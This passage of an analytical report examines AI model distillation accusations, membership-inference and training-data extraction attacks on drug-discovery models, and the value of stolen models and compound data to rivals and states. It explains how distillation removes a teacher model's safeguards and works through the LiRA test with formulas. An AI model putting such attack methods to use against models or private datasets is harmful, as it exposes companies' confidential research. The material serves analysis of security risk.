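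China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesperson who called them groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. On the question of a double standard, Fortune (2026) had already discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

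*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when the article was published in June. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. The argument that distillation is common practice therefore does not answer its complaint, and neither the ministry's quoted remarks nor Tian's address the accounts. Whether unauthorised distillation is unlawful is a separate question.

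### What a student model learns

Anthropic says its research found that distillation brings large gains in coding, data analysis, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It adds that a student model can become more helpful for dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges covered little of either. This is plausible, because general reasoning helps with most tasks, but the report gives no measurements. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, citing distillation as a further reason for them.

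According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. This is partly because the student's training data includes refusals only if the questions provoke them, and the student's developer can delete those examples. Other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, are not in the teacher's answers. The developer also does not get the teacher's training data or the algorithmic insights used to build that model, so it has to find its own way to improve on the teacher.

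A rival could distil a drug company's property predictor in the same way, by querying it with some of the billions of structures in suppliers' catalogues and training a student model on the predictions. The student would also learn the predictor's mistakes. It would probably do worst on unusual molecules like those in the owner's private collection, because public catalogues contain few of them. These are also the molecules for which the private data improved the predictor most.

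Drug companies face a more immediate risk from their own use of chatbots. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and that some requests contained confidential company material. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is true, a chemist who pastes an unpublished structure into a chatbot may disclose it to a firm that has no contract with the chemist's employer.

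### Testing whether a molecule was in the training data

Membership inference can test whether a molecule was in a model's training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. High confidence alone is weak evidence, though, because any competent model would be confident about molecules that are easy to classify.

The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, allows for this by comparing the target with shadow models, which are imitations that the attacker trains on similar data. Some have the candidate in their training data and some do not. The attacker then asks which group the target resembles more closely. If *p* is the probability that the target gives to the molecule's correct label, and *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the test is

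Λ = *N*(*s*; *μ*in, *σ*in²) / *N*(*s*; *μ*out, *σ*out²)

*N* is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The top curve describes the scores of shadow models trained with the molecule, and the bottom curve describes the scores of those trained without it. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the molecule was in the training data.

Suppose the target model gives the right label a probability of 97%, so *s* = 3.5. Scores from shadow models trained with the molecule average 3, scores from those trained without it average 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Then Λ is about 20, so the score is about 20 times as likely if the molecule was in the training data as if it was not. The odds that the molecule was in the training data also depend on what share of the candidates are training molecules. If one candidate in ten is, a ratio of 20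 gives a 69% chance that this one is. If one in a thousand is, the chance is only 2%.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated the attack's success by ignoring this problem, among others. Those tests often used models that were overconfident about their training data, made half the candidates training items, and set the threshold using answers that a real attacker would not have. The researchers repeated the attack on three sets of images and one of shopping records, with up to 256 shadow models. Training the target with standard precautions against overfitting made the attack much weaker, and starting from a model already trained on other data weakened it further. With realistic thresholds and at most one training item in ten candidates, the share of accusations that were correct often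 fell substantially from nearly all. The items flagged at the strictest settings also varied considerably between training runs.

### Krüger and colleagues' test on drug-discovery models

These experiments did not involve molecules, but *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on models that predict molecular properties. The team, which included researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca, used four public datasets. They trained each model on 45% of a dataset and kept another 45% for the attack.

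| What the model predicts | Training molecules | Attacks that beat guessing with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain | 859 | Both |
| Whether it causes mutations (the Ames test) | 3,264 | Both |
| Whether it binds to the protein carbonic anhydrase IX | 48,837 | RMIA only |
| Whether it blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells | 137,853 | LiRA only |

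RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, also uses shadow models, but compares the candidate with many other random molecules. For both attacks, the team measured the share of training molecules the attack found (the true-positive rate) without flagging any outside molecule by mistake (a false-positive rate of zero). They repeated everything 20 times.

On the smallest dataset, the median true-positive rate for most types of model was between 1% and 3%, or 9 to 26 of the 859 molecules, compared with two for guessing. The rates fell as the datasets grew. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, RMIA did at least as well as LiRA everywhere, and beat guessing on the two large datasets too.

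The team also compared six ways of presenting a molecule to the model: SMILES text, four kinds of fingerprint (lists of numbers that mostly record which fragments a molecule contains), and a graph, which treats atoms as points and bonds as the links between them. Graph models leaked least on every dataset, with median true-positive rates about 66% lower on average than those for the other models. On the two large datasets, neither attack did better than guessing against graph models when no false alarms were allowed. This protection did not reduce accuracy, and on the hERG data the graph models were among the best.

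A rate of 1% to 3% may understate the risk, because the molecules found were not a random sample. The attacks were better at finding the rarer class in each unbalanced dataset, which in a screening campaign is usually the active compounds. The difference was a factor of about three on the smallest dataset and up to 20 for some models on the large ones. On the two smaller datasets, where the team could check, the attacks also tended to find molecules unlike the rest of the training data. Krüger and colleagues note that such outliers may be a company's new leads.

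Against a typical model trained on the smallest dataset, LiRA found 23 training molecules when no false alarms were allowed and 100 when ten were. Of the 23, 21 were from the rarer class. Using both attacks together found 53 with no false alarms.

The apparent 91% accuracy of that last result depends on a test in which two in every three candidates were training molecules. A rival's list would contain a much smaller share. The attack found about 12% of the training molecules at a reported false-positive rate of 1.1%. At those rates, if a rival tested 10,000 candidates and ten were in the training data, the attack would flag about one of the ten and about 110 others, and the rival couldn't tell which was which. A stricter threshold would help, but the rival would have to choose it without knowing which candidates were training molecules.

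The paper lists other limits of the study. It covered only models that sort molecules into classes, not those that predict a number such as potency. The attacker had data from the same source as the target's, whereas a company's private molecules may be very different from any a rival has. The test also uses the molecule's correct label as well as its structure, so the rival has to know or guess how the molecule performed in the assay. However, the models leaked even though they had standard protections against overfitting.

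### Recovering whole molecules

Extraction is an attempt to obtain structures that the attacker does not already have, which membership inference cannot do. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. In its experiments, the attacker supplies the start of a DNA sequence and the model continues it, sometimes with stretches of its training data. The researchers then compare the output with the training data. An attacker could not do this, so they would have a set of possible training sequences without being certain of any of them.

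Chemical language models can also repeat their training data. *OLEDLM* (2026) presents a model that designs molecules for OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many screens. The share of its designs that were new fell from 89.4% after ordinary fine-tuning to 58.0% after a longer run of 20 passes through the data. The other 42% were molecules from the labelled training set. The researchers were studying design quality, not theft, but the result matters for drug companies because they also fine-tune on small private datasets. Anyone allowed to sample from such an overtrained model would receive training molecules without having to suggest any, but would not know which outputs came from the training set.

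*Extracting Training Data from Molecular Pre-trained Models* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct attempt to recover training molecules from a model. The attack targeted encoders, which turn a molecule into a long list of numbers for use in other tasks. A program assembled candidate molecules from rings and common fragments, then used the encoder's output to estimate which ones had been in the training data. On average across nine encoders, 49% of the molecules it selected had been in the training data, compared with less than 10% for random selection.

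This is a serious leak in principle, but the molecules were of little value. The encoders had trained on two million compounds from ZINC15, a public library, and the program built its candidates in one or two steps, so each was a ring with one or two fragments attached. It selected at most 200 at a time. Simple molecules like these are common in any large collection, whereas a lead compound is usually larger and more unusual. The attack was also less accurate in most tests when the attacker's reference data was less like the training data. With one encoder, for example, the share of correct selections dropped from 51% to 35% in the largest test.

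Most of the encoders were graph models, the type that leaked least in Krüger and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because a property predictor returns one number per molecule, while an encoder returns many. A company that chooses a graph model for privacy may therefore lose much of the benefit if it lets outsiders see the full encoding.

Partners in federated learning see still more, because they exchange gradients, which describe how each batch of data should change the model's weights. Ordinary customers never receive gradients. *GRAIN* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing graphs exactly from them.

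### When a yes reveals a rival's programme

Krüger and colleagues argue that a molecule's presence in the training data suggests that the owner is actively researching it. But companies buy many of their screening compounds from suppliers and add public data to their own, so a catalogue compound may be in the training data only because the owner once screened it or downloaded a record of it. The presence of an unpublished molecule would be much more informative, but a rival would rarely have one to test.

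The most likely exception is a rival working on the same target, whose chemists have independently made some of the same molecules. If the rival could reliably confirm that one of these molecules was in the training data, it would learn that it has competition. It would learn most from a model trained for a single target, since a general toxicity model may have been trained on compounds from every project in the company. Querying an online service would also be risky, because each query shows the model's owner a molecule that interests the rival.

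If the attack finds only 3% of the training molecules, a negative result for a molecule gives a rival almost no information about whether the owner is working on it. Krüger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that checking for a core structure instead of an exact molecule might be easier and just as revealing.

Membership inference is more useful to someone with a long list of candidates that were probably either all in the training data or all absent from it. For example, a partner that has withdrawn its assay data may suspect that a company's model still relies on it. The partner has the structures and labels, and does not need to be right about any one molecule. At the rates in the example above, a list of 1,000 compounds would produce about 116 flags if the company had trained on them and about 11 if it had not. Similar molecules from other sources could obscure this difference,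 so the partner would need a comparison list of closely related compounds that the company never had.

The same comparison could help authenticate stolen files. If tests consistently indicated that one of the models attributed to Novo Nordisk had been trained on compounds from the list FulcrumSec claims to have taken, that would be evidence that the model and the list came from the same company. Whoever has the weights can run such tests offline, with no query limits and unseen by the owner. The weights otherwise add little, as Jebreel and Sánchez note that attacks using a model's internals are only slightly better than those using its outputs. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) concludes that such attacks are less of a threat in practice than researchers usually assume, partly because reconstructing a dataset this way requires testing every possible record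 separately, which a thief who has copied the dataset itself, as FulcrumSec claims to have done, does not need to do.

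## What stolen models and compound data are worth to rivals and states

The commentator Ransomnews, quoted by Paganini, argued that a competitor or state-backed laboratory with Novo Nordisk's trained model "inherits capability, not just records", and that such a model keeps its value after a leak. Such arguments assume that the asset was expensive to make, that copying it costs almost nothing, that whoever obtains it can use it, and that using it gives them an advantage the owner would otherwise have kept. These assumptions hold to different degrees for a leading language model, a drug-discovery model and a compound library with assay data.

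### Cost and copying

The first premise is safest for language models and compound data. RAND's figures for even older language models ran to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a large company's assay results took decades of laboratory work to produce. Drug-discovery models can be much cheaper. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (OpenDDE Project, 2026) describes a leading open model with 655 million weights, trained mostly on 400 graphics processors. At four bytes per weight, it takes up 2.6 gigabytes. A drug company can also start from a published model. *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* (2025) comes from a team that had earlier fine-tuned published models on its company's internal data.

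The owner's spending on a model or dataset matters to a thief only if the thief would otherwise have to spend the same money. Anyone can download the OpenDDE model for free, so stealing a private model that is no better would save nothing. Compound data usually has no free equivalent. To reproduce it, a rival would have to work out which molecules the owner made, make them again and repeat the assays.

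Copying is cheap for all three assets, though slowest for a leading language model. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

### A leading language model

A company that already runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, has the computers, software and staff to run a stolen proprietary model. But it would gain less from the theft than one might expect from the model's training cost, because open-weight models are not much less capable.

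In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368. Epoch AI (2026), a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

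On these figures, stealing the best public model gives a thief a lead of three or four months over someone who downloads a free one. If it takes a month to get the stolen model working, a quarter to a third of that lead is gone. Most people who want the closed model can also pay to use it. Theft therefore matters most to people the developer refuses to serve and to those who want to remove the safeguards or resell the model.

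However, the gap may understate the value of a theft. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an intruder might be able to steal one of those. Copying may also have improved the free substitutes. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, that could partly explain why Kimi is so close, and the gap might widen if Anthropic stopped the distillation.

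A stolen model stays as it was at the time of the theft, while its owner builds newer ones. Algorithmic insights can be useful for longer, because a rival can apply them to its own future models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers write that these insights can bring substantial commercial and strategic advantages. A rival gains less if it has already found the same method itself.

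### A drug-discovery model

Free substitutes have also appeared quickly for models of how molecules bind to proteins. Co-folding models take a protein's sequence and a molecule's structure and predict the shape the two form together. Some also predict affinity, or how tightly the molecule binds.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built the best-known co-folding model, AlphaFold3. Google eventually released it in November 2024 under a licence that rules out commercial use. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), this spurred other researchers to develop Boltz-1, a fully open equivalent that appeared the same month. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, was trained on 1.2 million binding measurements and can predict affinity. According to the paper, AlphaFold3 is still better at predicting protein structures.

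Isomorphic's newer system, IsoDDE, is closed. It has the highest reported scores on several benchmarks, according to *STORM* (2026), which presents a competing model. But Isomorphic has not disclosed IsoDDE's training data, so the scores may reflect different data rather than a better method. A thief would want to know why it scores higher. If private measurements explain the lead, IsoDDE's weights contain something that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. If its training data happened to resemble the test molecules, much of the lead could disappear on a new project.

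The OpenDDE Project says in its paper that its open model, released in July 2026, matches IsoDDE at co-folding, but the paper also mentions a "remaining gap" on antibodies bound to their targets. In a test on 164 recently published structures of this kind, OpenDDE got 66.4% of the contact regions right, compared with 51.0% for the next best open model. OpenDDE does not yet predict affinity, which chemists need to choose between similar molecules. Open models may therefore be close to the best closed one at predicting shapes, but nobody outside Isomorphic can fairly compare them on affinity.

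*TerraBind* (2026) compares Terray's proprietary model of the same name with Boltz-1, because a fair comparison needs similar training data and both models had the same training-data cut-off date. Part of the test used crystal structures from Terray's own drug programmes, which outsiders do not have. A thief who took such structures could use them to find out which models work on real projects, as well as to train new ones.

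The commercial evidence on what a stolen model is worth is mixed. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November, partly to expand IsoDDE, so investors evidently expect a closed system to bring an advantage. The company behind the open Boltz models reports partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies. The drug companies could run the published models for free, so they presumably want computing, support or custom work, none of which a thief would get by stealing the weights.

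Private models of whole cells now have a free alternative too. In December Google DeepMind launched CellGemma, an open model that predicts how human cells will react to medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *Google lifts the lid on its CellGemma AI model* (2026). CellGemma may reduce the value of models like those attributed to Novo Nordisk, though nobody appears to have compared them.

The best reason to steal a private drug-discovery model is that it learned from data nobody else has. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They gave an AI agent nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. For each project, the agent saw a starting molecule and four related molecules with measurements, then spent five rounds designing better ones. It either wrote the molecules itself or used REINVENT 4, an established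 design program. Other models then predicted the properties of each design.

The agent met its objective in six of the nine projects. Neither way of designing molecules was consistently better, and success depended on how accurate the predictors were for each project's chemistry. In one GSK project, the solubility target was outside the range of the predictor's training data, and the agent missed it. The results are only predictions, since nobody made the molecules, and the team ran each condition only once. Even so, they suggest that design software is easy to replace, but a predictor trained on the right chemistry is not.

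A stolen predictor is most reliable on molecules similar to the owner's, which are also the ones the owner's patents are most likely to cover. If a rival moves to different chemistry to avoid the patents, the predictions get worse. The model would be most useful to a rival already working on the same target with similar but unpatented molecules.

### A compound library with assay data

Someone who has the measurements does not need predictions for those compounds, and can use the data to train future models. Better open models therefore reduce the value of stolen weights but increase the value of stolen data. A rival could fine-tune an open model on the owner's molecules, as in the PPAR experiment, and get much of what the owner's private model offers.

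The library also contains structures that the company has not patented. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so competitors eventually see many of the compounds a company wants to protect. With a stolen library, they would see these compounds earlier, along with others the company never tries to patent. A rival could use the extra time to make close relatives of a promising compound, or to look for a gap in the patent protection the owner is likely to seek.

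Failed results save a rival from repeating work, but usually less of it than the owner put in. Suppose a rival has five possible series for a target and exactly one of them will lead to a drug candidate. If its chemists cannot tell which one and try them in random order, the average number of failures before they find it is

(*n* − 1)/2 = (5 − 1)/2 = 2

If stolen files rule out three of the four bad series, two series remain, and the average number of failures falls to (2 − 1)/2, or one half. The rival saves the work of 1.5 failed series by learning about three. In this simple model, each negative result saves only half the work of repeating it, because the rival might have found the right series before trying the wrong one.

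A rival saves nothing by learning that a compound series failed if it would never have tried that series. The series may also have failed for a reason that does not apply to the rival, such as an unreliable assay or a change in the owner's strategy. But a rival can use thousands of failures together as training data. A model trained only on active molecules cannot learn what distinguishes them from inactive ones, and scientists publish their successes far more often than their failures.

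Assay names alone can reveal which targets a company is working on, and drug companies pay heavily for good targets. In October 2026 AstraZeneca agreed a deal worth up to $1.5 billion with the AI company insitro, mainly to find new targets for liver and heart disease, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). A list of targets is short enough to memorise, and a rival can act on it without using the owner's compounds.

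A company can't be sure that the drug target it has chosen will work, and most drug projects fail. A rival that steals the company's files may learn more from a target the company dropped after years of work, if the files record the reason.

The size of the advantage also depends on how many others have the files. A leaked model works as well as it did before, as Ransomnews points out, but if FulcrumSec's Stage 2 release is genuine, every competitor can download the same files. They might all catch up with Novo Nordisk to some extent, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

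### Laboratories, patents and provenance

Before selling a medicine based on a stolen structure file, a thief has to make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, work out how to manufacture it and run clinical trials. TMTPost's *AI制药2026* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, calls computing power, models, data, laboratory capability and clinical evidence all indispensable. A thief can take the models and data, and can rent computing power.

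A lack of design expertise is becoming less of an obstacle to using stolen data. Llompart and colleagues showed four chemists a mixture of molecules designed by their AI agent and molecules from companies' projects, and the chemists could not tell which were which. The chemists found the agent's reasoning plausible but incomplete. A similar agent could help a less experienced team work with stolen data, though the team would still need a laboratory.

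Patents stop a rival from selling a covered compound in countries where the patent is in force. They usually cover a family of related structures, so a small change to the molecule may not get around the patent. They do not stop anyone from learning from a failed series of compounds or choosing the same target. When Takeda bought the psoriasis drug zasocitinib from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022, for $4 billion in guaranteed cash according to BioPharma Dive, it acquired the rights to the drug and the trial results, which someone who had copied only the structure would not have had.

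A company that uses stolen data may also have to explain where the data came from. Larger companies inspect laboratory records before they license a drug or buy a start-up, and an excellent compound with no earlier research behind it would look suspicious. Regulators expect original records for the safety studies in an application, so a rival would have to repeat any studies it had stolen.

These checks work well for stolen compounds but poorly for stolen negative results. Regulators do not normally ask how a chemist thought of a molecule, and a rival's notebooks will not show which experiments it skipped. Knowledge of failures and targets is therefore the hardest kind of stolen information to detect, and it is also among the easiest to use.

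The objections also reduce the number of likely buyers. Large drug companies have the laboratories to use stolen research, but they risk losing patents, partners and their reputations. Criminals have less to lose but may not understand what they have taken, as FulcrumSec admitted about Novo Nordisk's models.

### The clinical record of AI-discovered drugs

The value of a drug-discovery model also depends on whether such models lead to better medicines. No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which compiles reports from companies, journals and trial registries. Three are in late-stage trials or beyond:

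| Drug | Condition | Stage | Results | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69% to 71% of patients after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo | Machine learning and physics simulations assessed over 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, results expected in October 2029 | In phase 2, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml on the top dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule |
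| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | Phase 3 still recruiting | The company says it used AI to optimise the antibody |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, against 14% for a rival drug with the same target. But zasocitinib is a weak example of AI discovery. Its target was already known, and Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

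Rentosertib is a better example, although its phase 2 trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The planned phase 3 trial would treat about 320 people for a year.

Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) cites Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial. She reports that few AI drugs have reached trials so far and that these tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, though this advantage may not last.

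Passing phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dosage, does not improve a drug's overall chances much. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain pass phase 3, so a drug entering phase 1 has a 6% to 7% chance of passing all three. If every AI-designed drug passed phase 1 but then did no better than other drugs, that chance would rise only to 8% to 10%.

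The drugs now in late trials came from older tools, so their results are weak evidence about models built in 2026. But a buyer who expects stolen models to pick more effective drugs has little clinical evidence to go on. The case for buying them to save time in the laboratory is stronger.

### Why states take an interest

Several obstacles that deter a company matter less to a government. A state can provide laboratories, and its own regulator and courts decide what local firms may sell at home. It may want stolen research to save domestic drug makers years of work, even if no single firm would pay for it. In a health emergency, it may want a vaccine sooner than its own scientists can develop one. Foreign patents and regulators are still obstacles if its companies want to export.

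The best-documented accusations date from the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers linked to China were trying to obtain research on vaccines, treatments and tests. China's foreign ministry replied that China was leading the world in such research and that spreading rumours about the country without evidence was immoral.

On 16 July 2020 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, together with Canadian and US agencies, published an advisory on attacks against vaccine developers in the three countries. The advisory attributed the attacks to APT29, a hacking group that it said was "almost certainly" part of Russian intelligence, and judged it highly likely that the group wanted to steal information about vaccines. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had nothing to do with the attacks. Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's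 sovereign wealth fund, argued that Russia had no need to steal the Oxford vaccine because AstraZeneca had already agreed to let a Russian company make it, but his argument did not apply to the other vaccines.

Five days later, US prosecutors published an indictment accusing two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, of hacking companies for more than ten years, partly for their own profit and partly for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the two had recently looked for weaknesses in the networks of firms working on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. China rejected the accusations. An indictment carries less weight than a conviction because it sets out only what prosecutors believe they can prove, and looking for weaknesses in a network does not show that files were taken.

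Governments made these findings without publishing all their evidence. The findings make it likely that states tried to get vaccine research, but do not show that any state developed a vaccine faster as a result.

In November 2020 Microsoft said that one Russian and two North Korean groups had attacked seven companies working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and that its software had blocked most of the attempts. The Russian embassy in Washington told Reuters that it had nothing to add to its earlier denials. This is one company's attribution, though Microsoft can see much of the traffic on its own services.

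Stolen medical research can also be useful to someone who has no laboratory. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that intruders had copied documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Some of them appeared online the next month, and the agency said the leakers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. It did not publicly name a culprit.

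Court findings on drug research are rarer and mostly concern insiders, such as a GSK scientist who pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to steal trade secrets for a start-up in China. A guilty plea establishes what the defendant did, but not that a government ordered it. The evidence of Chinese interest in Novo Nordisk's files is much weaker, since it consists only of FulcrumSec's claim.

The clearest public accusations in the race to build more capable AI are about distillation. Anthropic and US agencies made them against Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry rejected them. A few months' lead may be worth more to a state than to a company, especially in areas where open-weight models are further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap in cybersecurity roughly twice the one Raschka measured for general ability. An intelligence service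 with a stolen model could use that lead to break into networks without the developer seeing its requests.

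## Putting a money value on a model or a compound library

Experts can disagree enormously about what the same stolen files are worth. Yu Xue, the GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) scientist who pleaded guilty in 2018 to a trade-secret conspiracy, is the best-known example from drug research. The prosecution's economist put the loss she intended at more than $1 billion and the defence put it at zero, according to Chief Judge Chagares (2022), in *United States v. Xue*. Much of the confusion in such disputes comes from mixing up four quantities:

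- The owner's cost is what the company spent to make the asset.
- The owner's loss is how much worse off the company is because of the theft.
- The taker's gain is how much better off someone becomes by using the copy.
- The market price is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

The last three are usually close together when someone steals a car. But the owner of a copied dataset can keep using it, so the loss depends on what other people do with the copy. The table shows four possible outcomes for a dataset that cost $60 million to produce and that the owner could have licensed for $15 million. The figures are invented, are in millions of dollars, and exclude the cost of investigating the theft.

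| What happens to the copy | Owner's cost | Owner's loss | Taker's gain | Market price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 60 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A rival working on another disease skips some experiments | 60 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| A rival launches a competing drug first | 60 | 200 | 120 | 5 |
| The thief publishes it for free | 60 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The owner keeps its own copy in every row. In the third row, its loss is more than three times what the data cost, because it loses sales of a drug as well as control of a file.

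### Cost to recreate

Valuers generally use one of three methods. The cost method adds up what it would cost to recreate the asset today and deducts for anything out of date. Its main advantage is that a company can document the inputs, such as salaries, chemicals and computing bills.

The cost of recreating a trained model falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. The nearly $200 million that RAND cites for Gemini Ultra is what Google originally spent, and nobody would pay that much to recreate the model now that better ones are free to download.

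The cost of a compound library is a poor guide to its usefulness. A company may spend as much on a series that teaches it nothing as on one that becomes a drug. A valuation based on cost also tends to leave out time. Rebuilding a library might cost $60 million and take ten years, and a rival might pay far more than $60 million to avoid the wait.

One screening campaign may have produced assay results, the training data for a model and the evidence for dropping a target. An owner that claims the campaign's whole cost for each of these counts the same money three times.

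### Comparable deals and Arrow's paradox

The market method values an asset by the prices of similar ones. It works well for houses, which sell often and at known prices. But companies seldom sell a whole compound library or the weights of a private model, and the deals they announce usually combine several things.

AstraZeneca's agreement with insitro is typical. pharmaphorum reports that AstraZeneca will pay $40 million upfront and up to $1.46 billion more if the work reaches development and commercial milestones. The payments cover the use of insitro's platform to find both targets and lead compounds. insitro also has Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly and Gilead as partners, so AstraZeneca's payment is the price of one customer's project, not the platform.

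The headline figure of $1.5 billion is also more than insitro can expect to receive. If AstraZeneca pays a tenth of the milestone money, which is only an assumption, the deal comes to $186 million, about an eighth of the headline figure.

In April 2025, the US data company Tempus announced an agreement that is closer to a price for data. AstraZeneca and the drug developer Pathos agreed to fees of $200 million for licensing data and developing a cancer model. But the data came from patients, not from a compound library, and the fees also covered building the model.

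A company's share price also doesn't show how much its AI model is worth separately from its other assets. According to pharmaphorum, Iambic Therapeutics raised about $150 million when it listed on the Nasdaq in October 2026, at a valuation of more than $800 million. Its investors paid a single price for a share of an AI platform, automated laboratories and a cancer drug already in human trials.

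Prices for information are also scarce for a more basic reason, known as Arrow's paradox. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the paradox in 1962, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

Lawful sellers can partly solve this problem by having the buyer sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing a sample, or pay in stages as the information proves useful, which is one purpose of milestone payments. A model is easier to demonstrate than a dataset because the buyer can submit molecules whose assay results it already knows and score the predictions without receiving the weights, although enough queries would let it distil the model. Even a list of the assays in a dataset can reveal the owner's targets.

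No court will enforce a confidentiality agreement over stolen files, and a buyer cannot stop a thief from selling the same files again. Samples like the three models that FulcrumSec published are weak evidence about the quality of the rest. A cautious buyer will therefore offer much less than a lawful licence would cost, even for genuine, complete files.

### Expected income

The income method forecasts the money an asset will bring in and reduces it for risk and delay. The usual formula is

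*PV* = Σ *p*ₜ × *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

*PV* is the present value, *C*ₜ is the income in year *t* if the project succeeds, and *p*ₜ is the chance of receiving that income. The discount rate, *r*, reduces the value of income for each year of waiting. Drug companies use this method to decide which programmes to continue.

An income-based valuation is harder for a model or a dataset than for an asset that earns money directly. The valuer has to estimate how much less the company would earn without the model or dataset. Suppose a programme would be worth $500 million without the company's model, at a discount rate of 10%, and the model brings all the programme's future income forward by six months. The programme's value rises by about 5% (1.1^0.5 ≈ 1.049), so the model is worth about $24 million to that programme. If the model saves only one month, it is worth about $4 million.

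The calculation leaves out any extra months of sales under patent, but the main difficulty is estimating how much time the model saved, because the company cannot run the same programme again without it. The effect of a compound library is even harder to isolate, since chemists use it alongside models, published research and their own experience.

### Missing from the balance sheet

Company accounts rarely show what a model or compound library is worth, because accounting rules keep most internally built models and data off the balance sheet. Under the international standards that Novo Nordisk follows, a company must treat research spending as an expense in the year it occurs. It can record development spending as an asset only if it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. Drug companies usually judge that a new drug meets this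 test only when regulators have approved it or are about to.

Spending on early screening and the models that support it seldom qualifies as an asset, and the company cannot reclassify it later if the research turns out well. US rules also treat most research and development as an expense, although companies can record some of what they spend on software for their own use as an asset.

If another company buys the business, however, the buyer generally has to record identifiable assets, including unfinished research, at an estimate of their market value. The same dataset can therefore appear at zero in the accounts of the company that built it and at $100 million in the buyer's. These rules exist partly because outsiders could not check a company's own estimate of what its research is worth. A zero in the accounts means that the spending did not qualify as an asset, so it is not evidence that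 the data is worthless.

### A worked estimate of loss

An owner that wants to estimate its loss soon after a theft has to guess what others will do. Suppose thieves copy the data of a drug programme with a present value of $500 million. The owner might calculate

expected loss = programme value × chance that a rival uses the data × share of value lost if it does

Suppose the owner's advisers estimate the chance at 1% to 20% and the share at 5% to 40%. These figures are invented, but any of them would be hard to rule out.

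| Chance that a rival uses the data | 5% of value lost | 40% of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.25 million | $2 million |
| 20% | $5 million | $40 million |

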